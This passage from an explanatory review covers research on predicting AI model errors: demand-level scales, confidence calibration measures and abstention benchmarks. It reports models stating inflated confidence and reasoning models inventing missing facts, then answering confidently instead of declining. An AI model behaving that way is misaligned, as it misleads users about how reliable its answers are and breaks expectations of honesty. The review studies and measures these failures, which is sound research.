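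Next, GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and then reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale. This supports the claim that people can understand the scales, but it doesn't prove that the levels are correct, because there is no independent standard to compare them with.

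Two questions from the supplement to the *Nature* version illustrate the ratings. One, from a benchmark of medical calculations, is about a 58-year-old man, and the other is about population.

| Demand | Medical question | Population question |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 1 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 1 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4 | 0 |
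| Knowledge of applied sciences | 5 | 0 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | 0 |

The medical question involves easy arithmetic, but its demand for knowledge of applied science, which includes medicine, is at the top of the scale. A model with an ability of 4 in quantitative reasoning and 3 in applied science would probably fail it, which would look strange to anyone who had just seen the model solve harder sums.

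To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues run it on all the questions and keep only those in which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring. For information-finding at level 2, they keep the population question, where no demand exceeds 2, and discard the medical one, where a failure could easily come from missing knowledge. They plot the share of correct answers at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is essentially the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

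Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. This means it has about an even chance of correctly answering a question at level 4.3, though it can fail easier questions and pass harder ones. The estimate is based on roughly 3,800 questions, and the model answered 62% of them correctly. Adding 500 copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the share of correct answers at each level would be the same. The ability would also stay the same if other models joined the study, which is the main advantage over item response theory.

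The 15 models ranged from old base models to first-generation reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and small Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Larger models had more knowledge, while reasoning models did better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. They also did better at understanding other minds, but only about 300 questions tested this.

The scale is less reliable at the high end. The benchmarks contained few very hard questions, and the researchers fitted the curves assuming that every model's success rate drops to zero by level 20. Ability estimates above 5 depend partly on that assumption.

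### Can the demands predict a model's errors?

For each model, the researchers trained a small program to estimate the model's chance of success on a question, using the question's 18 demand levels and guessing score. They compared this program with two predictors based on the question's text. One uses averaged numerical representations of the words, and the other is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for this task.

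They tested the predictors on new questions from familiar tasks, and on tasks and whole benchmarks they had held back. The first number in each cell of the table measures discrimination, the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The second measures calibration as the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. All the figures are averages weighted toward the more accurate models.

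| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.75 / 0.04 |
| Word representations | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.11 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 / 0.04 | 0.79 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels distinguish successes from failures no better than the trained Llama model does, though they give more accurate probabilities. Their advantage grows as the questions become less familiar. One would expect this if the scales capture something general about the questions, while the other predictors partly learn patterns specific to particular benchmarks.

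The predictor is weaker on reasoning models than the averages suggest. For GPT-4o, its discrimination falls only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1 it falls from 0.85 to 0.71. At 0.71, given one success and one failure, the predictor would rank them in the wrong order nearly three times in ten. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues blame gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones, and they expect a broader collection to help. Most leading models now reason before answering, so the o1 figure is probably more relevant to current use.

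### A defect or the wrong yardstick?

Errors on easy questions may be a defect that better training will remove, and some of them do seem to have been of that kind. The weakest models in the ADeLe study often failed even at the lowest levels of demand, which the researchers attribute to an inability to follow the request. They describe a model's success rate at the bottom of the scale as "some kind of base reliability", and this rate was higher in later models. If a model eventually got every easy question right, it wouldn't matter to users whether its remaining errors looked human.

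The other interpretation is that human difficulty is the wrong measure of how hard a task is for a model. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the ADeLe preprint's co-authors asks why systems that handle advanced mathematics may struggle with games such as Pokémon, which seem less demanding. On this view, the result is not paradoxical, because the two tasks require different abilities and the model is stronger in some than in others.

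A model can fail at a task that people find easy because the task is long. Ten simple additions are no harder to understand than one, and a patient person would call the exercise easy. But if a model gets each sum right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all ten right about 60% of the time. On ADeLe's scales, the exercise would have the same level for quantitative reasoning as a single sum but a higher level for the time it takes. An error would then be predictable from the exercise's length and wouldn't show that the model can't add.

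ADeLe gives the second reading only limited support. It shows that several scales can predict a model's success fairly well, including on tasks the predictor hasn't seen, but not that they predict the failures people find surprising. Its 20 benchmarks include none of the five from the 2024 study, and none of its 18 scales is specifically about spelling, so it isn't clear that ADeLe would have predicted the trouble with easy anagrams or with "data". The overall discrimination figures also include comparisons between very easy and very hard questions, which an ordinary person could often rank correctly too. A more direct test would use only questions that nearly everyone gets right and check whether the demand levels separate the ones a model gets right from the ones it gets wrong.

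ADeLe's difficulty scale is also based more on people than the contrast suggests. People wrote the rubrics, and the supplement ties the levels to human success. For a question at level *l*, a group of 10^*l* people should have a more than 95% chance that at least one of them answers correctly. If people succeed independently, about 26% of individuals would answer a level 1 question correctly, 3% a level 2 question and 0.03% a level 4 question.

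The preprint's own example is hard to reconcile with this. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Almost any adult would say the basket, yet the preprint suggests that the task may be at level 4 for understanding other minds. If so, the level must describe the kind of reasoning involved rather than how few people can do it. The example is a good argument for separate scales, since a question can be trivial for people and still require an ability that a model lacks. But it also suggests that the levels don't yet have the fixed meaning the researchers want.

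The two readings are compatible in practice, because an error can be predictable and still worth removing. A user who gets a wrong answer to an easy question gains little from knowing that a 19-number profile would have predicted it, but developers could use the profile. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running the predictor before the model, so that a system can decline a question or send it to a different model when the chance of success is low. Users would then not have to learn what is easy for a model. However, a language model would have to rate each question first, and a rating error could let through questions the system was meant to catch.

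## Does a model's confidence fall as questions get harder?

How hard a question looks to people only roughly predicts whether a model will get it right. The model's own confidence might be a better guide. Users could then check the low-confidence answers instead of judging the questions themselves. This works only if confidence drops on the questions the model tends to get wrong. In most tests from 2025 and 2026 it does drop, but by much less than accuracy.

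### Ways to read a model's confidence

Confidence here is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the chance that an answer is right. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give different numbers for the same answer.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to look at token probabilities. A model produces text by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 1. This works less well when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that naming option C at the end of the reasoning inflates the probability of C as the final answer, however weak the reasoning was. Many proprietary services also withhold the probabilities.

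Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model and takes little extra computation, so most of the tests below use it. But the percentage is generated text like the rest of the reply. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution in *ConfidenceBench* that it may partly reflect how the request is framed rather than the model's real uncertainty.

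A method that takes more computation is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If seven replies out of ten give the same date, the confidence is 70%. This method detects guesses that vary, like the invented birthdays, but not an error the model repeats every time.

Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probe learns which activations tend to come before a right answer by training on questions with known outcomes. Outsiders can only do this with open-weight models, because it requires access to the activations.

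### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) · |acc(*m*) − conf(*m*)|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, acc(*m*) is the share of the bin's answers that are right and conf(*m*) is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

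The discrimination figures for the ADeLe predictors are values of a separate measure, AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If *c*⁺ is the confidence of a random right answer and *c*⁻ that of a random wrong one, then

AUROC = P(*c*⁺ > *c*⁻) + ½ · P(*c*⁺ = *c*⁻).

A score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance level.

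Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 easy questions right and 40 of 100 hard ones, and its confidence is 90% on every question. All 200 answers fall into one bin, where accuracy is 69% and confidence is 90%, so the ECE is 0.21. The AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers have the same confidence.

If the model stated 69% every time instead, its calibration error would drop to zero. But its AUROC would still be 0.5, so the user would have no better idea which 62 answers were wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for reporting both measures.

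The next table adds two more ways of stating confidence about the same 200 answers. It also gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better.

| Stated on easy questions | Stated on hard questions | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 69% | 69% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
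| 60% | 50% | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 98% | 40% | 0 | 0.84 | 0.13 |

The model that states 60% and 50% has the worst calibration in the table, but it separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the model in the last row. A user who knew this could just check the answers marked 50%, without taking the percentages literally.

Real models differ in the same way. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested models on questions about the contents of tables. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same ECE, 0.234 and 0.235, but their AUROCs were 0.52 and 0.81. GPT-4o's stated confidence was almost useless for finding its errors. The open-weight models Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 had similarly poor AUROCs, 0.52 and 0.54, and slightly higher ECEs.

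A model's confidence estimates can also rank questions usefully when they are badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%). The ECE was 0.51, but the AUROC was 0.71. The model resolved three of the eight conjectures it rated at 80 to 89%, and only two of the 42 it rated below 60%. Nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, but a mathematician choosing where to spend computing time would still do better with these estimates than without them.

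### The hard-easy effect

The hypothetical model that always states 90% confidence is underconfident by 8 points on easy questions and overconfident by 50 points on hard ones. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. Michael and colleagues favor a statistical explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. Confidence therefore ends up too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even if nothing biases the model toward overconfidence.

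The effect can also be an artifact of how researchers choose the questions. If they collect the questions a perfectly calibrated model answered with 90% confidence and keep mainly the ones it got wrong, the model will look badly overconfident on that set. A fair test has to set the difficulty without using the model's own errors.

Michael and colleagues built such a test, called LifeEval. It gives the model a person's sex and current age and asks it to guess their age at death. The model also states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. United States life tables give the real probability. The tasks range from easy, such as coming within 20 years for an 80-year-old man, to nearly hopeless, such as coming within one year for someone whose current age is unknown.

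Across the 11 models in the study, the real chance of success fell from 92% with the 20-year margin to just under 10% with the one-year margin. Stated confidence fell much less, from 81% to 34%.

The slope in the table measures how quickly overconfidence grows as questions get harder. A slope of about 1 means that confidence does not change with difficulty, while a slope of 0 means that it falls as fast as the chance of success.

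| Model | Group in the study | Average stated confidence | Average chance of success | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57% | 54% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53% | 54% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53% | 55% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54% | 54% | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 50% | 54% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
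| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 64% | 54% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 60% | 55% | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 64% | 53% | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72% | 54% | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 60% | 48% | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 80% | 53% | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The models hardly differ in how well they guess, so the differences in the last two columns come almost entirely from the confidence they state. Claude Haiku 3 behaved much like the invented model, with confidence around 80% however wide the margin. Models from the same developer don't group together, as DeepSeek and Anthropic each have one of the best models and one of the worst. Open weights don't determine the result either, since DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, has the lowest slope.

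The wording of a LifeEval question shows how hard it is, which limits how far the results apply to other questions. A margin of one year is recognizably narrow, but a model has no such cue when it recalls a date incorrectly. The study's five other question sets cover trivia, logic, reading and the detection of false answers. On these, the models were mostly underconfident on the science and reading questions and overconfident on the logic puzzles and false answers. Across all the sets, their stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

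ffrench-Constant and colleagues found an exception to the effect. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, individual words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds. On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to state 25%, the right figure for a blind guess among four options, but were right more often than that. Perhaps the wording of the options gave something away.

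Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores of the 15 models, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model of the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the worst score, 0.367. It gave most answers a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%.

The near-tie between the volunteer and Gemini 3.1 Pro is misleading, because Brier scores also improve with accuracy. Gemini was right 83% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by stating 83% confidence on every question. The volunteer was right 71% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 71%. Varying confidence from question to question therefore improved the volunteer's score much more than Gemini's. This was one person, but *GRACE* (2025), which used a quiz that reveals its clues one at a time, also found that the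 top human teams were better calibrated than the models it tested, and those teams were more accurate as well.

On Brazilian university entrance exams, *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) found that answers with low stated uncertainty were right more than 90% of the time, and that uncertainty rose with the difficulty the models perceived. The models reported both their uncertainty and the perceived difficulty, so the link between them doesn't show that either is accurate. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy on science questions for instruction-trained models, mostly because the models kept giving the same few high confidence scores.

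A model's rating of a question as easy can be a poor reason to trust its answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added misleading details to problems from a graduate economics exam, and the details hurt performance most on the problems the models had rated easiest.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known figures on overconfidence come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. It reported calibration errors of 73 to 89% for the models of the time. These errors are the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, so the two measures aren't interchangeable.

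Calibration errors have since fallen. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in autumn 2026, the top model answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39%. The lowest calibration error was 20%, for a model with 46.5% accuracy. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces part of the leaderboard as of May 1, 2026. The last column of the table below adds each model's accuracy and calibration error. If the model gave this sum as its confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be the same.

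| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Constant confidence with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38% | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67% | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8% | 79% | 87% |

Accuracy varies nearly sixfold in this table, while the last column stays between 82 and 97%. Much of the fall in calibration error since the launch could therefore come from models getting more questions right, without any change in how they state their confidence. Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.5, the two open-weight models, have the largest calibration errors, but they also have the lowest accuracy. The leaderboard doesn't report AUROC, which would show whether the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

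The launch figures also exaggerate how overconfident models were in general. Experts could submit only questions that several leading models had failed (or, for multiple choice, answered no better than chance). Selecting questions this way makes even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect. An earlier copy of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* cites an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggesting that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

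Calibration error also doesn't measure how often a model makes things up. OpenAI gives two extreme examples. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, but the error would be 100% if the same model were always right.

### What post-training and reasoning do to confidence

In 2023, post-training appeared to damage calibration. In OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, the base model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, but the match was clearly worse after post-training. One possible reason, which Michael and colleagues also raise, is that people prefer confident answers, so training on human preferences rewards confidence whether or not it is justified.

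That result is about token probabilities in one old model, so it doesn't conflict with newer evidence that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.04, against 0.15 for the six chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

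It's harder to say that reasoning training caused this. The reasoning models were generally newer or larger, and Michael and colleagues told every model, including the chat models, to work step by step. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they counted as a chat model, had a slope within the reasoning models' range. LifeEval also suits models that can work through a calculation, because the probability it requires can be calculated.

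Varying the reasoning effort within a single model gives a cleaner comparison. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three settings, its Brier scores were 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. The score improved from low to standard effort, then changed little. Brier scores also reflect accuracy, so some of the gain may come from better answers rather than better calibration.

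*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four OpenAI reasoning models on Humanity's Last Exam and on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems.

| Model | Easy math: correct | Easy math: stated | Last Exam: correct | Last Exam: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96% | 100% | 8% | 93% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 100% | 13% | 96% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 99% | 18% | 77% |
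| o3 | 97% | 84% | 20% | 55% |

All four models reason before answering, but o1's confidence fell by only 7 points between the two tests while its accuracy fell by 88. Reasoning alone evidently doesn't make confidence follow difficulty. o3 did better, as its confidence fell by 29 points, but it was underconfident on the easy problems and overconfident on the hard ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

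Although o3 stated lower confidence on the harder test, its confidence was little help in telling which answers were right. When Han and colleagues replaced it with random numbers between 0 and 100, the calibration error barely changed, rising from 34% to 36%. They also saw no strong relation between confidence and accuracy within that test.

The models' reported confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. When Han and colleagues told the models to explain their confidence as well as their answers, o3's average confidence on the easy problems rose from 84% to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, even though it didn't provide the explanation. The other three models' calibration errors stayed the same.

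Newer models still differ in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that when the models answered questions as agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while the confidence Anthropic's Fable 5 stated was much closer to its accuracy.

### Predicting success before the model writes

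A model's activations may contain information about its chances of answering correctly that its stated percentage doesn't reflect. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on activations taken after a model had processed a question but before it began its answer. They used only open-weight models, with questions on mathematics and programming.

The probes predicted success fairly well. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model that answered 72% of the math questions correctly, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor that used only the words in the question. The advantage was smaller in programming, where the best probe scored 0.91 and the word-based predictor for the same model scored 0.86. Some of what the probes detect in programming questions may be little more than the topic.

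Lugoloobi and colleagues compared human and model difficulty on about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. Each problem already had a human difficulty score, calculated from secondary school students' results using item response theory. The team trained one set of probes on model activations to predict this score and another to predict how often the model would succeed. The probes predicted the human score much better, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

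They then varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They measured the match with human difficulty on the competition problems, and the values in the last two columns on three other sets of math questions.

| Reasoning effort | Match between predicted model difficulty and human difficulty | Accuracy | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About 0.65 | 86.6% | 0.78 |
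| High | About 0.45 | 92.0% | 0.64 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that model and human difficulty diverge as a model reasons more. This is plausible, since a model that can solve most of the problems students find hard will fail for other reasons. But the first column compares human difficulty with the probe's predictions, not with the model's actual failures, and those predictions got worse as reasoning effort rose. Noisier predictions would match human difficulty less well even if the same problems were still hard for the model. The study can't fully separate the two explanations, but either is a problem for a user who relies on how hard a question looks.

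The length of a model's reasoning is also weak evidence of whether it is struggling. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students found hard, including problems it could reliably solve. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that models didn't consistently write longer answers when questions were too hard for them.

The experiments show that a probe, a separate program trained on hundreds or thousands of marked answers, can extract information from these models about whether they will fail. They don't show that the models use that information when they write a percentage. The study also leaves open how much the probes would add to the models' stated confidence, because it mainly compared them with question length and word counts instead.

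If the probes do turn out to predict success better than the stated percentages, some overconfidence occurs because the model's text omits information present in its activations. Developers could then train models to state this information, for example by rewarding calibrated confidence, or they could act on the probe directly. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried the second approach, using probes to choose among five models or reasoning settings for each question. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and cost about 70% less. With a proprietary model, only the developer could do any of this, and users would still see just the percentage.

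The signal is weakest at high reasoning effort, the setting where many current models do their hardest work. A more complex probe recovered most of the lost AUROC at that setting, reaching 0.76, but its predictions of the model's success rate on the competition problems had a correlation of only 0.11, much worse than the simple probe's. Any probe may be limited before the answer begins, because success depends partly on reasoning that hasn't happened yet. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore treats confidence before and after reasoning as separate estimates based on different information. Lugoloobi and colleagues read the activations only before the answer began, so their results don't show whether the signal returns once the model has worked through the problem.

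## Do models decline to answer when they should?

A sign that a model is about to fail helps users only if it changes the reply. A model should decline when nobody could answer the question as written, and also when the question has an answer the model doesn't know. Recognizing a flawed question mostly takes careful reading, while recognizing a gap in knowledge takes something like the confidence estimates in the previous section. A model can be good at one and poor at the other, so researchers test them separately.

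### Questions that nobody can answer as asked

*AbstentionBench*, from Meta's AI research group, covers 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds. In the table below, the leopard and dog examples come from the paper, and the others are invented.

| Kind | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows, and more detail wouldn't help | Will it rain in Lisbon on this day in 2060? |
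| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who holds the marathon world record? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on who is asking | Is Rome a nicer city than Paris? |
| Underspecified context | The facts supplied are incomplete | How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 mg per kg? (No weight given) |
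| Underspecified intent | The question has several possible meanings | When is Mother's Day? (No country given) |

These kinds of question overlap. For example, "Who is the prime minister?" could be both stale and unclear in intent. Abstention also includes requesting missing information, such as the dog's weight, and correcting a false premise, such as that leopards have wings.

After reviewing a shortlist of 82, Meta's researchers took 17 of the datasets from earlier work and made the other three from well-known mathematics and science tests. For these three, they picked problems that state facts before the question and paired each with a copy that left the facts out. An invented problem such as "Ana has 12 eggs and breaks 3. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" They did the same with a set of medical questions by deleting the details about the patient. For stale questions,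 they compared the October and December 2024 versions of a regularly updated dataset and marked the questions whose answers had changed. No model could know about those changes, so the best it could do was warn that its information might be out of date.

The datasets also contain questions that models should answer, so the test can detect needless refusals too.

### Abstention recall and precision

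Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. Abstention precision is the share of its declined questions that really were unanswerable:

recall = unanswerable questions declined / all unanswerable questions

precision = unanswerable questions declined / all questions declined.

On a test with 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions, a model that declines all 100 has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. A model that declines just one question, correctly, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 2%. Neither model would be much use, but each could look perfect if only its higher score were reported.

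A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response in AbstentionBench was an abstention. The researchers labeled 300 responses by hand, used half of them to refine the judge's instructions and tested it on the rest, where it agreed with them 88% of the time. If the judge errs equally often on every model, its mistakes will make the differences between models look smaller than they are. The hand-labeled responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so they don't show how well the judge handles reasoning models. The judge was also given the benchmark's label for whether the model should abstain. Its instructions warned that the label might be wrong, but seeing it could still have biased the verdicts toward matching it.

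### What AbstentionBench found

Across the ten models in the main comparison, average recall ranged from 54% for OLMo 7B to 71% for Qwen2.5 32B, so even the best model gave a definite answer to more than a quarter of the questions that had none. GPT-4o reached 69%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 66%.

Results varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Models did almost perfectly on a set of questions about unknowable things, such as future events and unsolved problems, but almost always failed to abstain on the medical questions without patient details. Those medical questions are multiple-choice, which may push a model to pick an option. Models generally handled questions with unknown answers well and had more trouble with missing details, false premises and matters of opinion.

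More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining. On grade-school math problems with the facts removed, the models that solved more of the intact problems also abstained more. But on the stale questions, the more accurate models abstained less.

The researchers concluded that model size has almost no effect. Meta's instruction-trained Llama 3.1 models support this, with recall of 66% at 8 billion parameters, 64% at 70 billion and 68% at 405 billion. However, among the Tülu 3 models in the same study, the larger model has a clear advantage. These are versions of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI post-trained and released at every stage.

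| Stage | 8B: accuracy | 8B: recall | 70B: accuracy | 70B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Tülu, after training on example responses | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Tülu, after training on preferences | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Tülu, after reinforcement learning | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |
| Meta's own post-trained version | 70% | 66% | 74% | 64% |

Meta and the Allen Institute started from the same 8-billion-parameter base model, but their finished versions differ by 15 points in recall. The training recipe evidently matters a good deal and can make up for a large difference in size.

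Most of Tülu's improvement came from the preference stage. The final stage, which rewards checkable answers, lowered average recall by one or two points. The researchers suspect that rewarding clear-cut answers makes a model worse at handling questions that don't have one, but the small drop is weak evidence for this.

Tülu's recall on questions with incomplete context fell sharply in the first stage of post-training, possibly because the training examples included few such questions. Its training data also included examples from CoCoNot, one of the datasets in the test, which may have given it an advantage on other parts of the test.

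The overall gain is compatible with the 2024 *Nature* study, in which post-training made models avoid questions far less often. The *Nature* questions all had answers, while recall in AbstentionBench counts only questions that have none. A model can learn to attempt more answerable questions and also to object to more unanswerable ones.

### Reasoning training and abstention

The study's best-known result is that reasoning training lowered abstention recall by an average of 24 percentage points. The average covers two open-weight models, each compared with the instruction-trained model its developers started from. Recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for DeepSeek's reasoning version of it, and from 71% for Qwen2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1, which are relative drops of 30% and 39%. Accuracy rose by 3 and 5 points, respectively.

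The loss also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are supposed to be strongest. Models often made up the missing facts and then used them to solve the problem. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit in steps from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention recall got worse on one set of unanswerable word problems and didn't improve on another.

The models' reasoning often included doubts, but a definite answer still followed. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, recall rose but precision fell, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to interrupt its reasoning with "Wait" and reconsider. Doubt in the reasoning is therefore a noisy warning, because it also appears before correct answers.

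The method may have made the drop larger. To stop s1.1 from reasoning indefinitely, the researchers inserted the words "Final Answer:" after its reasoning, but they did not do this for the original Qwen model. The cue might have prompted s1.1 to produce a number when it was about to ask for the missing information.

The result for o1 also suggests that a reasoning model needn't be bad at abstaining. Its average recall was only three points below GPT-4o's, and it abstained on 95 or 96% of the grade-school problems with missing facts at low, default and high reasoning effort. On the graduate-level science questions, its recall was 63% at low effort, 78% at the default and 60% at high effort. That set contains fewer than 198 questions, so chance may explain part of the variation. The study had no matched version of o1 without reasoning training, so it can't isolate the effect of that training.

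The researchers also tried a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, that described when a model should abstain. It raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly reducing precision, so some of the failures must come from how models respond by default. The researchers doubt that the prompt improves models' grasp of uncertainty.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and all the questions are in English. The results don't establish whether a leading model of late 2026 would ask for missing information, such as the dog's weight.

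### Questions with answers that the model doesn't know

More recent figures on gaps in knowledge come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Every question has a short, definite answer, so a model should decline only if it doesn't know the answer.

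The company used GPT-5 to write questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources, and to filter out ambiguous or overly easy ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as no attempt. Another language model grades the replies. The models being tested can't search the web, and are instructed that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly.

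Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partially correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the questions a model declines. The test has two main measures besides accuracy:

net score = 100 · (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The net score, which the company first called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. Each wrong answer cancels a right one. A model with probability *P* of being right gains an expected *P* − (1 − *P*), or 2*P* − 1, points by answering, so it should answer only when *P* is above 50%. The instructions don't include the size of the penalty.

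The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. It is nearly the same as the measure that the *Nature* study called ultracrepidarianism, but its denominator also includes partially correct answers. Calculated from OpenAI's SimpleQA figures for two of its small models, the rate is 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. These rates aren't comparable with those on AA-Omniscience, because the questions are different.

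At launch, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of the measure and suggest halving the penalty as one remedy. Even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions.

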